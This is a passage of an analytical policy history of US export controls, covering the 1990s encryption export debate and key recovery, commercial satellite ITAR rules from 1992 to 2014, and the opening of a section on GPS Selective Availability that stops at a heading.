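In April 1993 the Clinton administration tried allowing strong encryption as long as the government could obtain a spare key. It proposed putting a device called the Clipper chip in new government telephones. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Treasury would each hold part of the key to every chip, and investigators with legal authority could combine the parts to listen to calls. The administration adopted the system in 1994 for sensitive but unclassified government calls and hoped companies would follow, but they refused, mainly because government agencies would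 hold the keys. In July 1994 the administration agreed to consider private key-holders. By 1996 it had replaced the term "key escrow" with "key recovery", which emphasized the benefit for users who lose their keys.

### Key recovery as the price of export

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton signed an order that moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. Under rules issued that December, companies could export products with key recovery at any key length. They could also export 56-bit products without key recovery after a one-time review, but only if they committed to developing key recovery within two years. The Commerce Department gave this permission for six months at a time and renewed it for companies that kept to their timetable. More than 60 companies submitted plans, according to testimony at a June 1999 hearing (Senate Commerce Committee,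 *S. 798, the Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade*, 2002).

The key recovery scheme needed the support of other governments, because foreign customers who objected to a spare key could buy from suppliers in countries that did not require one. Other governments were unenthusiastic. In its 1997 guidelines, the OECD said only that national policies "may" allow lawful access to keys, and the European Commission expressed strong reservations. A group of cryptographers and computer scientists warned that key recovery would create a new route for unauthorised access and make systems much more expensive.

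The FBI wanted to go further. In September 1997 its director, Louis Freeh, told senators that manufacturers should have to build key recovery into products sold inside the United States. Vice President Gore replied that this was the FBI's view and that the administration's policy had not changed. By the spring of 1998 the Commerce Secretary, William Daley, was saying that the policy was right but its implementation was a failure.

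On 16 September 1998 the administration dropped the key recovery condition. *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998), a White House fact sheet, states that "requirements for key recovery plans are eliminated" for 56-bit products. Companies could export stronger products to selected industries with or without key recovery. On 16 September 1999 officials promised to allow exports of products of any key length. The table gives the main steps.

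| Date | Exportable without an individual licence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 40-bit mass-market software | Short review |
| December 1996 | 56-bit products; any key length with key recovery | For 56-bit products, a commitment to add key recovery within two years |
| December 1998 | 56-bit products; any key length for US subsidiaries and for banks, health bodies and online merchants in 46 countries | One-time review |
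| January 2000 | Any key length for non-government users; retail products for governments too | One-time review, then reports on sales |
| October 2000 | Nearly any product for any user in the European Union and eight other countries | Notice to the Commerce Department |

From 1998 these permissions excluded seven countries that the US government listed as sponsors of terrorism: Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria.

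### Foreign products

Opponents of the controls argued that foreigners could already get strong encryption elsewhere. Their best evidence came from Lance Hoffman of George Washington University, who told the Senate Commerce Committee in June 1999 that his team had found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 22% more than in December 1997. At least 167 of them used algorithms too strong for an American company to export without government approval. One Estonian firm advertised "Strong crypto. Long keys. No export restrictions." Hoffman judged foreign and American products to be of similar quality on average.

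The survey counted products but had no data on how many people used them. Americans for Computer Privacy, the industry's main lobbying group, sponsored it, and Hoffman worked on it with the research arm of Network Associates, which sold encryption software. Brokat, a German company that had barely existed in 1994, provided better evidence of lost sales. It first succeeded by selling German banks stronger encryption than they could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998 it had half of the European internet banking market, according to a committee of outside advisers to the Commerce Department.

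Officials agreed that the foreign products existed but doubted that they mattered much. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at Commerce, told the senators that 128-bit encryption was available and would soon be widely available, but that far fewer people used it than the number of products suggested. Barbara McNamara, NSA's deputy director, said that foreign products were often less secure and harder to use than their makers claimed. In the month the new rules took effect, the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce office that issued them, wrote in its *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000) that a "small" number of countries could make highly sophisticated encryption products. Its *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) said that the number was growing, but that a core group of leading firms supplied much of the world's cryptography. The law required Commerce to explain in these reports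 why its remaining controls would work, so it had a reason to play down foreign supply.

Hoffman's count and Commerce's statement could both be accurate, since hundreds of small products can exist while most people use software from a few large firms. Which mattered more depended on whom the control was meant to stop. A terrorist needed only one good foreign product to get strong encryption. Senator John Ashcroft asked Reinsch whether a group could buy encryption from Siemens in Germany and use it to send messages into and out of the United States without breaking American law. Reinsch said that it could, and that the policy had never aimed to prevent this. McNamara added that the government could usually find a way to deal with a single user. NSA worried that strong encryption would become so common that ordinary traffic, most of which it could still read, would become unreadable. A control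 on the leading American firms could still help prevent that.

The usual rules on foreign availability did not apply to encryption. Clinton's reasons, given in his 1996 order, were that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed and that discussing the matter in court might reveal secrets. Reinsch told the senators that if foreign availability were reason enough to lift controls, the government would also have to stop controlling machine tools, biological toxins and the ingredients of chemical weapons.

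American diplomats had also been trying to reduce the foreign supply of encryption. Until December 1998 the Wassenaar Arrangement exempted mass-market encryption software of any strength. The United States then persuaded the other members to control mass-market products above 64 bits. Each country could still approve such exports, so the agreement restricted supply less than it appeared to. It should still have slightly eased the pressure on Washington to relax its own rules, but Washington relaxed them nine months later.

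Foreign supply explains why the controls could not keep strong encryption from determined users. In March 1998 Network Associates showed that even an American product was hard to contain. It could not export its 128-bit program, PGP, but it could export a book containing the specifications. A Swiss company wrote a new version from the book, and a Dutch firm sold it under the PGP name. But the controls had been hard to enforce for some time, and a gradual rise in the number of foreign products does not explain why the administration gave way when it did.

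### The 1996 expert report and the 1998 machine

In May 1996 a National Research Council committee published *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society*. Kenneth Dam, a former Deputy Secretary of State, chaired the committee, and its members included people from the intelligence world. The committee concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended allowing exports of DES and relaxing export controls gradually without abolishing them. It called key escrow unproven and advised the government to experiment with it but not to promote it aggressively.

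Within five months of the report, Gore announced that 56-bit products could be exported. The administration described its plan as broadly consistent with the committee's advice, but it tied the recommended key length to key recovery, which the committee had advised against pushing. The report probably made 56 bits a respectable limit, but it did not end key recovery, which became a condition of export only after the report came out.

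The 56-bit limit soon looked weak. Volunteers broke a DES key for the first time in 1997, by sharing the search among computers on the internet. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, then built a dedicated machine for less than $250,000, and in July 1998 it found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. In January 1999 the same machine, working with nearly 100,000 personal computers, needed 22 hours and 15 minutes. (The Congressional Research Service runs these last two attacks together and dates both to July 1998.)

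The administration freed 56-bit exports two months after the machine's first success. Officials may have done so because their codebreakers could break 56-bit keys, but that does not explain the 1999 decision to free 128-bit keys, which nobody could find by brute force. The machine did more to strengthen the case of the companies, who accepted the 1998 relaxation and immediately replied that customers needed something stronger than a cipher that had just been publicly broken.

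### Congress, the companies and the courts

More than 100 companies and organisations formed Americans for Computer Privacy in March 1998. Its members included the National Rifle Association and the Law Enforcement Alliance of America as well as Microsoft and America Online, so the industry did not look isolated. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in a report that the existing policy would cost the US economy between $35 billion and $96 billion by 2002. That total included indirect effects, such as slower growth in online business, that were hard to measure with confidence.

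By 1999 both chambers were considering serious bills. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act had 257 sponsors in the House, a majority of its 435 members. The administration was threatening a veto, however, and the sponsors were 33 short of the two-thirds needed to override it if every member voted. Five House committees produced five different versions of the bill, and those from the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees strengthened the President's power to restrict exports. In the Senate a milder bill, the PROTECT Act, passed the Commerce Committee on 23 June. At the hearing on it, Senator John Kerry, a former prosecutor who had favoured caution, said he had changed his mind because the United States could no longer control the market alone.

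The administration reversed its position quickly. On 10 June Reinsch objected to the PROTECT Act because, among other things, it would decontrol products with keys of up to 64 bits and let stronger products go to more users and countries than the administration would consider. Fourteen weeks later the administration allowed exports of products with any key length to nearly every private market in the world. The journalist McCullagh (1999) pointed out in *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change* that Attorney General Janet Reno was still warning Congress about encryption in July.

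When reporters asked what had changed, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre denied that companies had forced the decision and said that the Pentagon had written the first draft (White House, *Press Briefing by Deputy National Security Advisor Jim Steinberg*, 1999). He said he objected to the bills because they removed the government's right to review products before export and to learn afterwards where they had gone, both of which the new policy kept. That difference is real, but it does not explain the concession on key length. Hamre also said that he had asked two committee chairmen for protection against the legislation, which suggests that officials feared it might pass. The bills fit the timing of the retreat better than any other pressure on the administration.

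The Defense Department also wanted strong encryption in commercial products because its own networks depended on them, a motive that probably deserves more weight than it usually gets. *Preserving America's Privacy and Security in the Next Century*, a report to the President by Cohen, Reno and colleagues (1999), states that 2.1 million of the department's computers connected to networks on an average working day and that 95% of its communications went over public circuits or used commercial hardware and software. The department could no longer rely on equipment built only for the military. If export rules discouraged companies from building strong encryption into ordinary products, its own networks would be less safe.

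Court cases put pressure on the controls over source code, the form in which programmers write a program. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1996 a federal judge in California held that source code is speech and that requiring Bernstein to get a licence before publishing it was an unconstitutional restraint. An appeals court agreed in May 1999, though the Justice Department asked it to reconsider. Other judges sided with the government. In March 1996 one dismissed the complaint of Philip Karn, who could legally export a printed book of source code but not a disk of the same code. In July 1998 a judge in Ohio rejected another free-speech challenge, which an appeals court later revived.

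Even a complete victory for Bernstein would have freed source code, but not necessarily the finished programs that companies sold. The January 2000 rules did lift the restrictions on openly published, royalty-free source code. The government added that clause to an earlier draft after protests from companies and privacy groups. The lawsuits are a plausible reason for the clause, but they don't explain the larger decision on retail products well.

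### What the agencies got in return

The agencies may have accepted strong encryption because they had found other ways to get at messages, which would make this a case of defensive maturity. The 1999 policy did come with substitutes for the controls it relaxed. Companies still had to submit each product for a one-time technical review, and for many products they had to report sales afterwards. Sales of non-retail products to foreign governments still needed a licence because, as Hamre told a reporter, "we insisted on it."

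Reinsch said that the review was mainly meant to decide whether a product counted as retail. The Pentagon also wanted technical information from it. Hamre complained that companies often sent marketing material instead, and said that the sales reports would help the agencies develop tools for the new environment. An intelligence service can benefit from knowing how a product works and who uses it, because exploiting a mistake in the software may be easier than searching through all the keys. On this reading, the agencies gave up weak keys in exchange for information.

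The administration proposed a Technical Support Center at the FBI to help federal, state and local investigators deal with encrypted evidence. Reno said the idea had come from the industry. Clinton sent Congress a bill that would have given the centre $80 million over four years and protected its methods from disclosure in court, but no member introduced it in that Congress.

Officials' statements do not suggest that these substitutes were ready. In June 1999 James Robinson, head of the Justice Department's criminal division, told the Senate Commerce Committee that technical help was essential but that widespread criminal use of encryption "would quickly overwhelm any possible law enforcement technical response". In September Hamre said that the agencies would have to develop new tools and that this would take a lot of research. Reno hoped that existing legal powers would be enough. Asked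 whether the government could read a terrorist's message encrypted with a key longer than 64 bits, she would not describe any methods but thought it was "going to be possible".

The NSA appears to have built much of its substitute for export controls after they were relaxed, although officials could have been hiding a capability they already had. In 2013 the *New York Times*, the *Guardian* and ProPublica reported, from documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden, that the agency had spent billions of dollars since 2000 on getting around encryption. Its methods included influencing technical standards and persuading companies to weaken products.

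Officials had not learned that the danger was smaller than they had feared. Reno said at the announcement that the policy would lead more criminals and terrorists to use encryption. Robinson had already described a child pornography ring that used encryption to hide thousands of images, and a hacking case in which investigators never found out how much the suspect had done. The agencies appear to have accepted a second-best arrangement while they could still negotiate its terms. If Congress had passed the SAFE Act as its sponsors wrote it, the agencies would have lost the review and the sales reports as well.

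### What stayed controlled and what police encountered

Encryption stayed on the Commerce Control List in 2000. Companies still needed a licence to sell products such as high-end routers to governments outside the favoured countries, and to export code-breaking tools to any country. In the 2000 fiscal year the Bureau of Export Administration processed 1,094 licence applications for encryption, 37% fewer than the year before, and denied nine. In 1999, before the new rules, it had denied only 20 of 1,749. The old system had worked more by discouraging companies from designing strong products than by refusing sales. From October 2000 makers of web browsers, email programs and retail operating systems no longer had to report where their products went, so the agencies soon lost some of the information they had bargained for.

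From 2000, Congress also required the federal courts' annual wiretap report to state how often investigators met encryption and whether it stopped them from understanding what they intercepted. For more than a decade, the reports listed no cases in which it did. The report for 2012 listed four, and the next year's listed nine. By 2019 the annual count had risen to several hundred, after messaging apps that encrypt everything by default had become common.

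Robinson's prediction that criminals would quickly overwhelm the police did not come true in the first ten years. However, the figures would miss any case in which an investigator did not apply for a wiretap because the investigator expected to hear nothing useful. The figures also leave out encrypted computers and phones that police seize, and everything that NSA does abroad.

### The flaws of 2015

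The weak encryption of the 1990s lasted much longer than the rules that had produced it. When a browser connects securely to a website, the two first agree on which kind of encryption to use. Because of the export limits, programmers in the 1990s included both a strong kind and a deliberately weak "export-grade" kind. After 2000 the only reason to keep the weak option was compatibility with old software, but many programmers left it in.

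In March 2015 researchers published an attack called FREAK, which exploited the 512-bit limit that the export rules had set on public keys. Browsers use a public key to exchange the secret key for a session. Public keys need to be much longer than secret ones because they can be broken by factoring a large number, without trying every possibility. An attacker who intercepted a connection could alter the browser's opening message so that it appeared to ask for export-grade encryption. The website then sent a 512-bit key, and a bug in several popular browsers made them accept a key that they had not requested. By 2015 the attacker could break such a key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing power, and then read or change the traffic.

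About a third of encrypted websites, including the NSA's public site, still accepted export-grade keys when the researchers checked. In May another team described Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on a secret key. Software makers fixed both problems fairly quickly, and there is no public record of large-scale theft through either. Programmers share the blame for leaving unused code in place for fifteen years, but the code existed because the government had required weak keys. That requirement was meant to weaken foreigners' encryption, but it ended up exposing Americans who had always been free to use strong encryption.

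### Did the security services lose something real?

McNamara told the senators that intelligence is worth little if it arrives late, so a message may be useless by the time NSA decrypts it. McNamara was also concerned about volume. Many of the world's communications were still unencrypted in 1999, including those of drug traffickers and weapons dealers who had never bothered to protect them, and software that encrypted everything automatically would shield these people from NSA without any effort on their part. Supporters of the controls drew a comparison with the telephone, which criminals had used for decades because it was convenient, even though they knew police could tap it. Determined users would always find strong encryption, but most people use whatever comes with the product, so default settings matter a great deal to an eavesdropper.

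This argument is stronger than its critics usually acknowledged, and the wiretap figures after 2012 support it. The rise came with apps that encrypted messages by default, much as McNamara's reasoning would predict. But it came much later than she feared, and export controls probably could not have prevented it. Foreign companies could have written such apps too, and American companies could have sold them at home under any version of the 1990s rules.

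The usual reply is that the agencies gained more from digital technology than they lost to encryption. Peter Swire, the White House privacy adviser who spoke at the 1999 announcement, made this case with Kenesa Ahmad in 2011. They called the period a golden age of surveillance because investigators could now obtain location records, lists of a suspect's contacts and huge databases that had not existed before. Encryption also prevents crime by protecting bank accounts and company secrets from thieves, as Robinson had told the senators when arguing against the bill. But a record of whom a suspect called cannot always replace the suspect's words, which may be the only thing that would help in a kidnapping or a planned attack.

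McNamara offered to give the senators the details in a classified briefing. The National Research Council's committee, which had also considered the secret side of the question, had concluded in 1996 that the public could debate encryption policy adequately without classified information. That may be right, but without it outsiders cannot measure what NSA stopped being able to read.

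## Commercial satellites, 1992 to 2014

In 1992 and 1996 the US government moved commercial communications satellites from the Munitions List to the less strict Commerce Control List. Congress put them back in 1999 and barred the President from moving them again, then reversed that decision in 2013. Between 1999 and 2013, American manufacturers blamed the rule for billions of dollars in lost sales, and a French company advertised satellites with no American parts. The episode became a standard example of an export control that backfired, though the evidence for the damage is weaker than the industry claimed.

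### Why a communications satellite is sensitive

Communications satellites relay telephone calls, television and data. The most valuable ones are in geostationary orbit, which means they circle above the equator at the same rate as the Earth turns and so stay over one spot. In 2006 such a satellite cost $200 million to $500 million, and three American and two European companies dominated the market, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*.

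Some civilian satellites have features that armies want. In 1997 GAO listed nine, including antennas that resist jamming and crosslinks, which send data from one satellite to another without a ground station. Satellites and ballistic missiles also share some kinds of parts, such as accelerometers, small rocket motors and systems that control which way the craft points.

The Defense and State Departments worried most about the launch. American rockets could not meet demand in the 1980s, so satellite manufacturers looked abroad, including to China. Sending a satellite to China for launch counted as an export even if its owner was not Chinese. The manufacturer had to spend several years discussing with the rocket's engineers how to join the satellite to the rocket, and similar knowledge can make a missile more reliable.

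The government protected the technology mainly by putting conditions on licences rather than refusing them. The Defense Department approved each company's plan for guarding its technology, and department monitors attended technical meetings and the launch. In September 1998 GAO told the Senate that neither State nor Commerce had ever denied a licence for a satellite launch.

### The move to Commerce, 1992 to 1996

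President Reagan agreed in 1988 to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites. After the Chinese government killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress banned such launches unless the President waived the ban in the national interest. Presidents repeatedly granted waivers.

In November 1990 President Bush ordered officials to take dual-use items off the Munitions List unless this would endanger national security. The aim was to match CoCom's lists, which treated commercial satellites as industrial goods. In October 1992 export control of about half of the commercial communications satellites moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department. State kept control of those whose sensitive features exceeded set limits.

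The split affected manufacturers in 1993, when US sanctions on China over missile technology blocked exports of satellites controlled by State but not those controlled by Commerce. Companies also preferred Commerce because it had fixed deadlines and explained its refusals.

The State Department formed a working group in 1995 with Defense, Commerce and the intelligence agencies. That October, consistent with the group's findings, the Secretary of State agreed to narrow the list of sensitive features but refused to transfer jurisdiction over the remaining satellites to Commerce. Commerce appealed to President Clinton, who transferred jurisdiction over all of them in March 1996.

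State and Defense won some concessions. Five agencies would decide satellite licences by majority vote, whereas normally a Commerce official made the first decision. But satellite makers no longer needed a separate State licence to give a foreign launch company technical help, as long as they discussed only the basics of attaching the satellite to the rocket.

Industry pressure best explains the 1996 decision. The manufacturers and Commerce got nearly everything they asked for, over the objections of the departments responsible for security. Officials could fairly argue that other governments already treated these satellites as civilian goods, but they had not found that the nine features were harmless.

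### Loral, Hughes and the Cox Committee

In January 1995 a Chinese Long March rocket failed while carrying Apstar 2, a satellite built by the American company Hughes. In February 1996 another failed while carrying Intelsat 708, built by Space Systems/Loral. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) describes how an insurance broker then refused to arrange cover for future launches until the Chinese launch company had explained the failure. The launch company set up a review committee with engineers from Loral, Hughes and European firms, but no US official took part.

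The engineers' analysis may have shown China what was wrong with its rocket. According to The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy*, Commerce officials had looked at the failure analysis and decided that a licence they had issued in February 1994 covered it. Congressional investigators concluded that the companies had needed a licence from State. Loral later agreed to pay $20 million to settle the charges, and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million.

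Both rockets failed before Clinton announced the 1996 transfer that critics blamed. Hoffner mistakenly places the Intelsat failure after the transfer. The partial transfer of 1992 is more plausibly to blame, because it made two departments responsible for different parts of the same launch.

GAO's *Better Interagency Coordination Needed on Satellite Exports* examined 43 launch campaigns in China, Russia and Ukraine between 1989 and early 1999. It found possible violations in 14 and transfers of sensitive technology in at least three, two of which raised national security concerns. Eight licences, all issued by Commerce, lacked some of the usual safeguards.

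In 1998 the House created a select committee under Representative Christopher Cox to investigate technology transfers to China. It concluded that Loral and Hughes had committed a serious violation by performing a defence service without a licence. Congress passed the law behind the 1999 rule in October 1998, acting on the allegations while the inquiry was still under way. The committee did not finish its report until January 1999, so the rule was not a result of the report, although accounts of the affair often present it as one.

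The law returned all satellites and their parts to the Munitions List from March 1999. Satellites became the only dual-use items required by statute to stay on the list, so no later President could reclassify them in response to foreign competition. The law also required the government to monitor most foreign launches at the manufacturer's expense, and the President to submit a certification to Congress before any transfer to China.

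This remedy was much broader than the offence. The companies had shared knowledge about a rocket with China. Congress responded by treating all commercial satellites, and all parts specially made for them, as weapons, including those sold to Canada.

### What the rule cost

Under ITAR, the regulations for the Munitions List, the owner of a foreign satellite containing one controlled American part needed US permission to send it to another country. American manufacturers also needed permission to discuss technical details with a customer, talk to insurers in London or return a faulty foreign part for repair.

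Most of these requests were approved, but often slowly. *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues, 2008), a study for the Pentagon, draws on interviews with the main American manufacturers. One reported an average wait of 80 days with a standard deviation of 70, which made it hard to promise a customer a date. Another supplier said that a European team had to send an Australian colleague out of a meeting. State's caseload for all arms exports rose from about 35,000 in 2000 to more than 60,000 in 2005, and companies said its licensing staff had shrunk.

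The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) estimated what export controls cost the space industry, using a Commerce Department survey answered by 202 companies and business units. Compliance cost the industry an average of $49 million a year between 2003 and 2006, and the burden was heaviest for small suppliers. The companies estimated that they had also lost $2.35 billion in foreign sales because of ITAR over the same four years. State had denied fewer than 1% of applications, and the companies mainly blamed long processing times for the lost sales.

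Commerce repeated the survey on a larger scale for the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). Of the 3,780 organisations that took part, 995 used the export control system for space products. About a third of these reported losing sales between 2009 and 2012, worth $988 million to $2 billion in total. That is $250 million to $500 million a year, less than the $588 million a year in the earlier survey, despite the larger number of participants. Most organisations that reported losses put them below $2 million.

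Respondents also described losses that are harder to put in dollars. Of these respondents, 257 said the rules had led foreign customers to avoid American products or design their systems without them, and one company described itself as "the supplier of last choice". Eighty-three had dropped or changed a line of space business, but only 19 had moved production or research abroad.

These surveys are good evidence of compliance costs, which companies can read from their accounts, but weaker evidence of lost sales. A customer may have blamed export rules when the real reason was price, and companies that wanted the rules changed had a motive to believe that explanation.

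### How far did American market share fall?

The industry's main evidence was its shrinking share of the world market, but estimates of the decline varied widely. In 2001 Flight International reported the Satellite Industry Association's claim that the American share had dropped from 75% to 45% in a single year. Marion Blakey, who led the Aerospace Industries Association, wrote in Breaking Defense in 2012 that the share had fallen below 30% by 2008. The studies for the Pentagon and the Air Force found smaller declines.

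| Source | What it counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight International | Communications satellite market | 75% (ten-year average) | 45% (2000) |
| The Space Review | Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (since 1999) |
| Breaking Defense | "Space commerce" | About 70% | Under 30% (2008) |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, citing the 2007 study | All satellite manufacturing revenue | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) |
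| Van Atta and colleagues | Commercial geostationary satellites, by revenue | 68% (1995–1999) | 58% (2000–2006) |

The 45% figure probably reflects a single year's orders. In 2000, American companies won 13 of 29 orders and European companies won the other 16. A single year is weak evidence in a market this small. Van Atta and colleagues put the American share of geostationary revenue at 37% in 2005 and 75% in 2006.

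The measured decline also depends heavily on which satellites are counted. The Air Force Research Laboratory found that the American share had fallen by 20% for all commercial communications satellites since 1999 but by only 10% for geostationary ones. The gap probably comes from the late 1990s, when the American company Iridium launched 88 satellites into low orbits to serve mobile phones. Those launches raised the American share in the years that critics used as their baseline. Iridium later went bankrupt for reasons unrelated to export rules.

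### How much did the rule cause?

The return to the Munitions List coincided with a slump. World revenue from satellite manufacturing fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999, according to Via Satellite (2000). The dot-com crash followed. Customers also needed fewer satellites, because the average one could do about nine times as much as in 1990. The slump hit American customers especially hard, and they mostly bought American satellites, so it would have reduced American manufacturers' market share as well as total sales.

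European companies had also begun competing before the rule changed. Alcatel and the companies that became EADS entered the market aggressively in the mid-1990s. The French state owned part of Alcatel, and governments often tied satellite purchases to foreign policy.

ITAR probably encouraged some of Europe's public support for its own suppliers, which makes the effects of the two harder to separate. Some American companies told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the European Space Agency had directed firms to find non-American suppliers, and the agency had also funded competing products. It may have wanted to avoid ITAR as well as build up European industry.

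Van Atta and colleagues devised a better test than comparing total market shares. They listed every large buyer of commercial geostationary satellites and checked whether it had moved away from American manufacturers after 1999. Only one clearly had. Telesat Canada had bought fifteen American satellites before 1999, then bought its next three from the European company Astrium, and told an American manufacturer that export controls were the reason. Arabsat also blamed ITAR, but the researchers found that it had never bought an American satellite. (The Space Review had called Lockheed Martin its traditional builder.)

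Van Atta and colleagues counted 19 commercial geostationary launches in 2005 and 16 in 2006. At that rate, a loss of ten percentage points over seven years equals roughly twelve satellites, of which Telesat's three would be a quarter. The Space Review gave a higher estimate in 2006. It counted more than six Chinese orders that had gone to European and Israeli suppliers, and satellite executives thought American companies had avoided bidding for another three to six contracts elsewhere. If all of these were lost American sales, the rule could explain nearly the whole fall.

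The true figure is probably nearer the lower estimate, because many of the satellites in the higher one had not flown by 2006 and the American companies might have lost some of the contracts anyway. The comparison is also imperfect because revenue is counted in the year of launch, often two or three years after the order, so some satellites counted after 1999 had been ordered under the old rules. In addition, State controlled about half of all commercial communications satellites until 1996.

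The American share recovered while the 1999 rule was still in force. Hoffner found that the share was returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013. William Reinsch, the former head of export controls at Commerce, had said in Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) that the lost share was gone permanently. The recovery is hard to reconcile with the claim that ITAR had crippled American companies, but it does not prove that the rule was harmless, since they might have done even better without it.

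### The "ITAR-free" satellite

In 2002, Alcatel began marketing a satellite without controlled American parts, which customers could launch on a cheap Chinese rocket without the US government's permission. The first, Apstar 6, went to a Hong Kong company and was launched in April 2005.

Politicians and officials, including Secretary of Defense Robert Gates in a 2010 speech, cited these satellites as proof that the control was creating foreign competitors. The market data fit that claim poorly, because Alcatel had already doubled its share to more than 20% by 2004, before any ITAR-free satellite had reached orbit.

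A State Department investigation found that the Spacebus 4000, the most profitable of the satellites marketed as ITAR-free, had always contained controlled American components. Suppliers such as Aeroflex of New York had sold the parts without the required licences. By 2013 Thales Alenia Space, which had taken over Alcatel's satellite business, had abandoned the ITAR-free line.

The rule may have had a more lasting effect on the market for components. Van Atta and colleagues looked at the engines that raise European satellites to their final orbit, and every one they could trace came from a single American company, Kaiser Marquardt. European companies and space agencies were developing a replacement, partly to avoid ITAR. Yet American suppliers had 27% of the known contracts on European satellites launched between 2002 and 2005, compared with 28% for those launched between 1998 and 2001. The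 contract records were incomplete and did not show the value of most contracts. Also, a supplier that loses a design competition may not lose sales for several years.

### The Section 1248 report

In the defence authorisation act for 2010, Congress required the Defense and State Departments to assess the effects of removing satellites from the Munitions List. They responded in April 2012 with the *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy*, usually called the Section 1248 report after the part of the act that required it.

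For each item, officials asked whether it was unique to military use or gave American forces an important advantage, whether foreign suppliers sold it, and what a country with little experience in space could do with it. They then considered whether Commerce's rules could control the remaining risk.

They judged that two kinds of satellite could safely move to Commerce, along with most of their parts:

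- communications satellites without classified components;
- satellites that photograph or measure the Earth, if their performance fell below set limits.

The departments said a country new to space could use these satellites for basic military communications, imaging or jamming. But such a country could often buy similar equipment elsewhere, so a stricter American rule would not stop it. If foreign manufacturers avoided American parts, Washington would also learn less about what other countries were building. Moving the satellites to Commerce's control would let Washington keep getting some of that information, because exporters would still need licences for many destinations.

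Purely military and intelligence satellites and the most powerful imaging satellites stayed on the Munitions List. The list also still covered help with foreign launches and investigations of launch failures, even for satellites that had moved to Commerce. The strictest rules therefore still applied to the activity that had caused the trouble in 1995 and 1996.

The report showed how poorly the 1999 law matched the danger. For launches in Russia, companies had to guard the table that had held the satellite, even after workers had attached the satellite to the rocket. But the law did not require anyone to monitor American and Russian engineers discussing how to adapt a Russian engine for an American rocket. In 2011 the Pentagon reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7% without extra conditions and denied or returned 0.3%.

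To exclude China, the departments proposed that officials normally refuse any export to it or to any other country under an American arms embargo. Commerce's usual rules let a foreign company re-export a product without a US licence if controlled American parts make up less than 25% of its value. The departments proposed to withhold this exemption for embargoed countries, so a European satellite with a single specially designed American connector would still need a US licence to be exported to China.

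### The 2013 law and the 2014 rules

The defence authorisation act for 2013, which became law that January, gave the President back the power to reclassify satellites. The Pentagon then applied a two-part test. An item stayed on the Munitions List if it was inherently military, or if it gave the United States a critical military or intelligence advantage and almost nobody else sold it, and all other items could come off the list. The new rules took effect for most satellites in November 2014, but the ban on exports to China remained.

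The main difference from 1996 was that the embargo on China remained. In 1996, leaving the Munitions List had also freed satellites from some of the sanctions on China. Kevin Wolf, the Commerce official who led the reform, later said that Congress had made keeping the embargo a legal condition. No American content, however minor, could go to China. The relaxation therefore helped allied customers most and did nothing for buyers who had wanted ITAR-free satellites to launch on Chinese rockets.

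The new rules had little visible effect on market share in their first few years. Hoffner concluded in 2020 that they had not made a significant difference, mainly because China remained closed. Satellites often take at least three years from order to launch, so the rules could hardly have affected revenue figures before 2017. From 2019, SpaceX launched thousands of Starlink satellites it had built for its own use, which made national market share a poor measure of export success.

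The United States later loosened these controls further. In October 2024 the Commerce Department dropped licence requirements for exporting some imaging and servicing spacecraft to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom, and certain parts to more than 40 partner countries. The State Department proposed moving more space items to Commerce's list.

### Why Congress changed its mind

The case for reform depended on foreign supply, because without it the departments could not have argued that a stricter American rule achieved nothing. But European companies had been selling comparable satellites since the 1990s, so foreign supply does not explain why Congress waited until 2013. The control itself had encouraged extra supply in the form of ITAR-free satellites, but these had nearly disappeared by the time the law passed, so they probably mattered more as a political argument than in the market.

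The companies had complained since 1999, using surveys, job figures and a simple story about French competitors, but for more than a decade they could not change the law. Their pressure kept the issue under discussion, but it had been strong for too long to explain why the law changed when it did.

The Pentagon's position changed more. In the 1990s it had opposed giving Commerce control of satellite exports. By 2010 Gates was arguing publicly for reform, and in 2012 the Defense Department told Congress that the 1999 rule weakened the suppliers that American forces depended on. Blakey noted that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the command responsible for space supported the change. Members of Congress who had voted for the rule on security grounds could now cite the military's advice to drop it.

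Hoffner plausibly suggests that shrinking defence budgets gave the Pentagon a new reason to want healthy commercial suppliers. But the automatic spending cuts Hoffner cites began in March 2013, two months after the reform became law, and the administration had started reviewing export controls in 2009. Officials may have expected the cuts, since Congress had written them into law in 2011, though a wish to protect suppliers was already part of the argument for reform.

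The Pentagon's support was probably the most important driver, but it might not have been enough without the ban on exports to China. The 1999 rule responded to fears about Chinese missiles, and by 2012 neither department claimed that those fears had faded. They had found a way to loosen the rule for Canada and France without loosening it for China.

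## GPS accuracy for civilians, 1990 to 2000

From March 1990 to May 2000, the US military made the civilian signal of the Global Positioning System (GPS) less accurate worldwide so that enemies could not aim weapons with it, a practice it called Selective Availability. The restriction could not distinguish between countries, as satellite export rules could with Canada and China, because a navigation satellite's signal reaches everyone below it. When President Clinton ended the practice, officials said the armed forces had tested another defence and could now block the signal in a war zone while leaving it on elsewhere. None of the export relaxations of the 1990s came with such an explicit claim that a substitute defence was ready.

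### How Selective Availability worked

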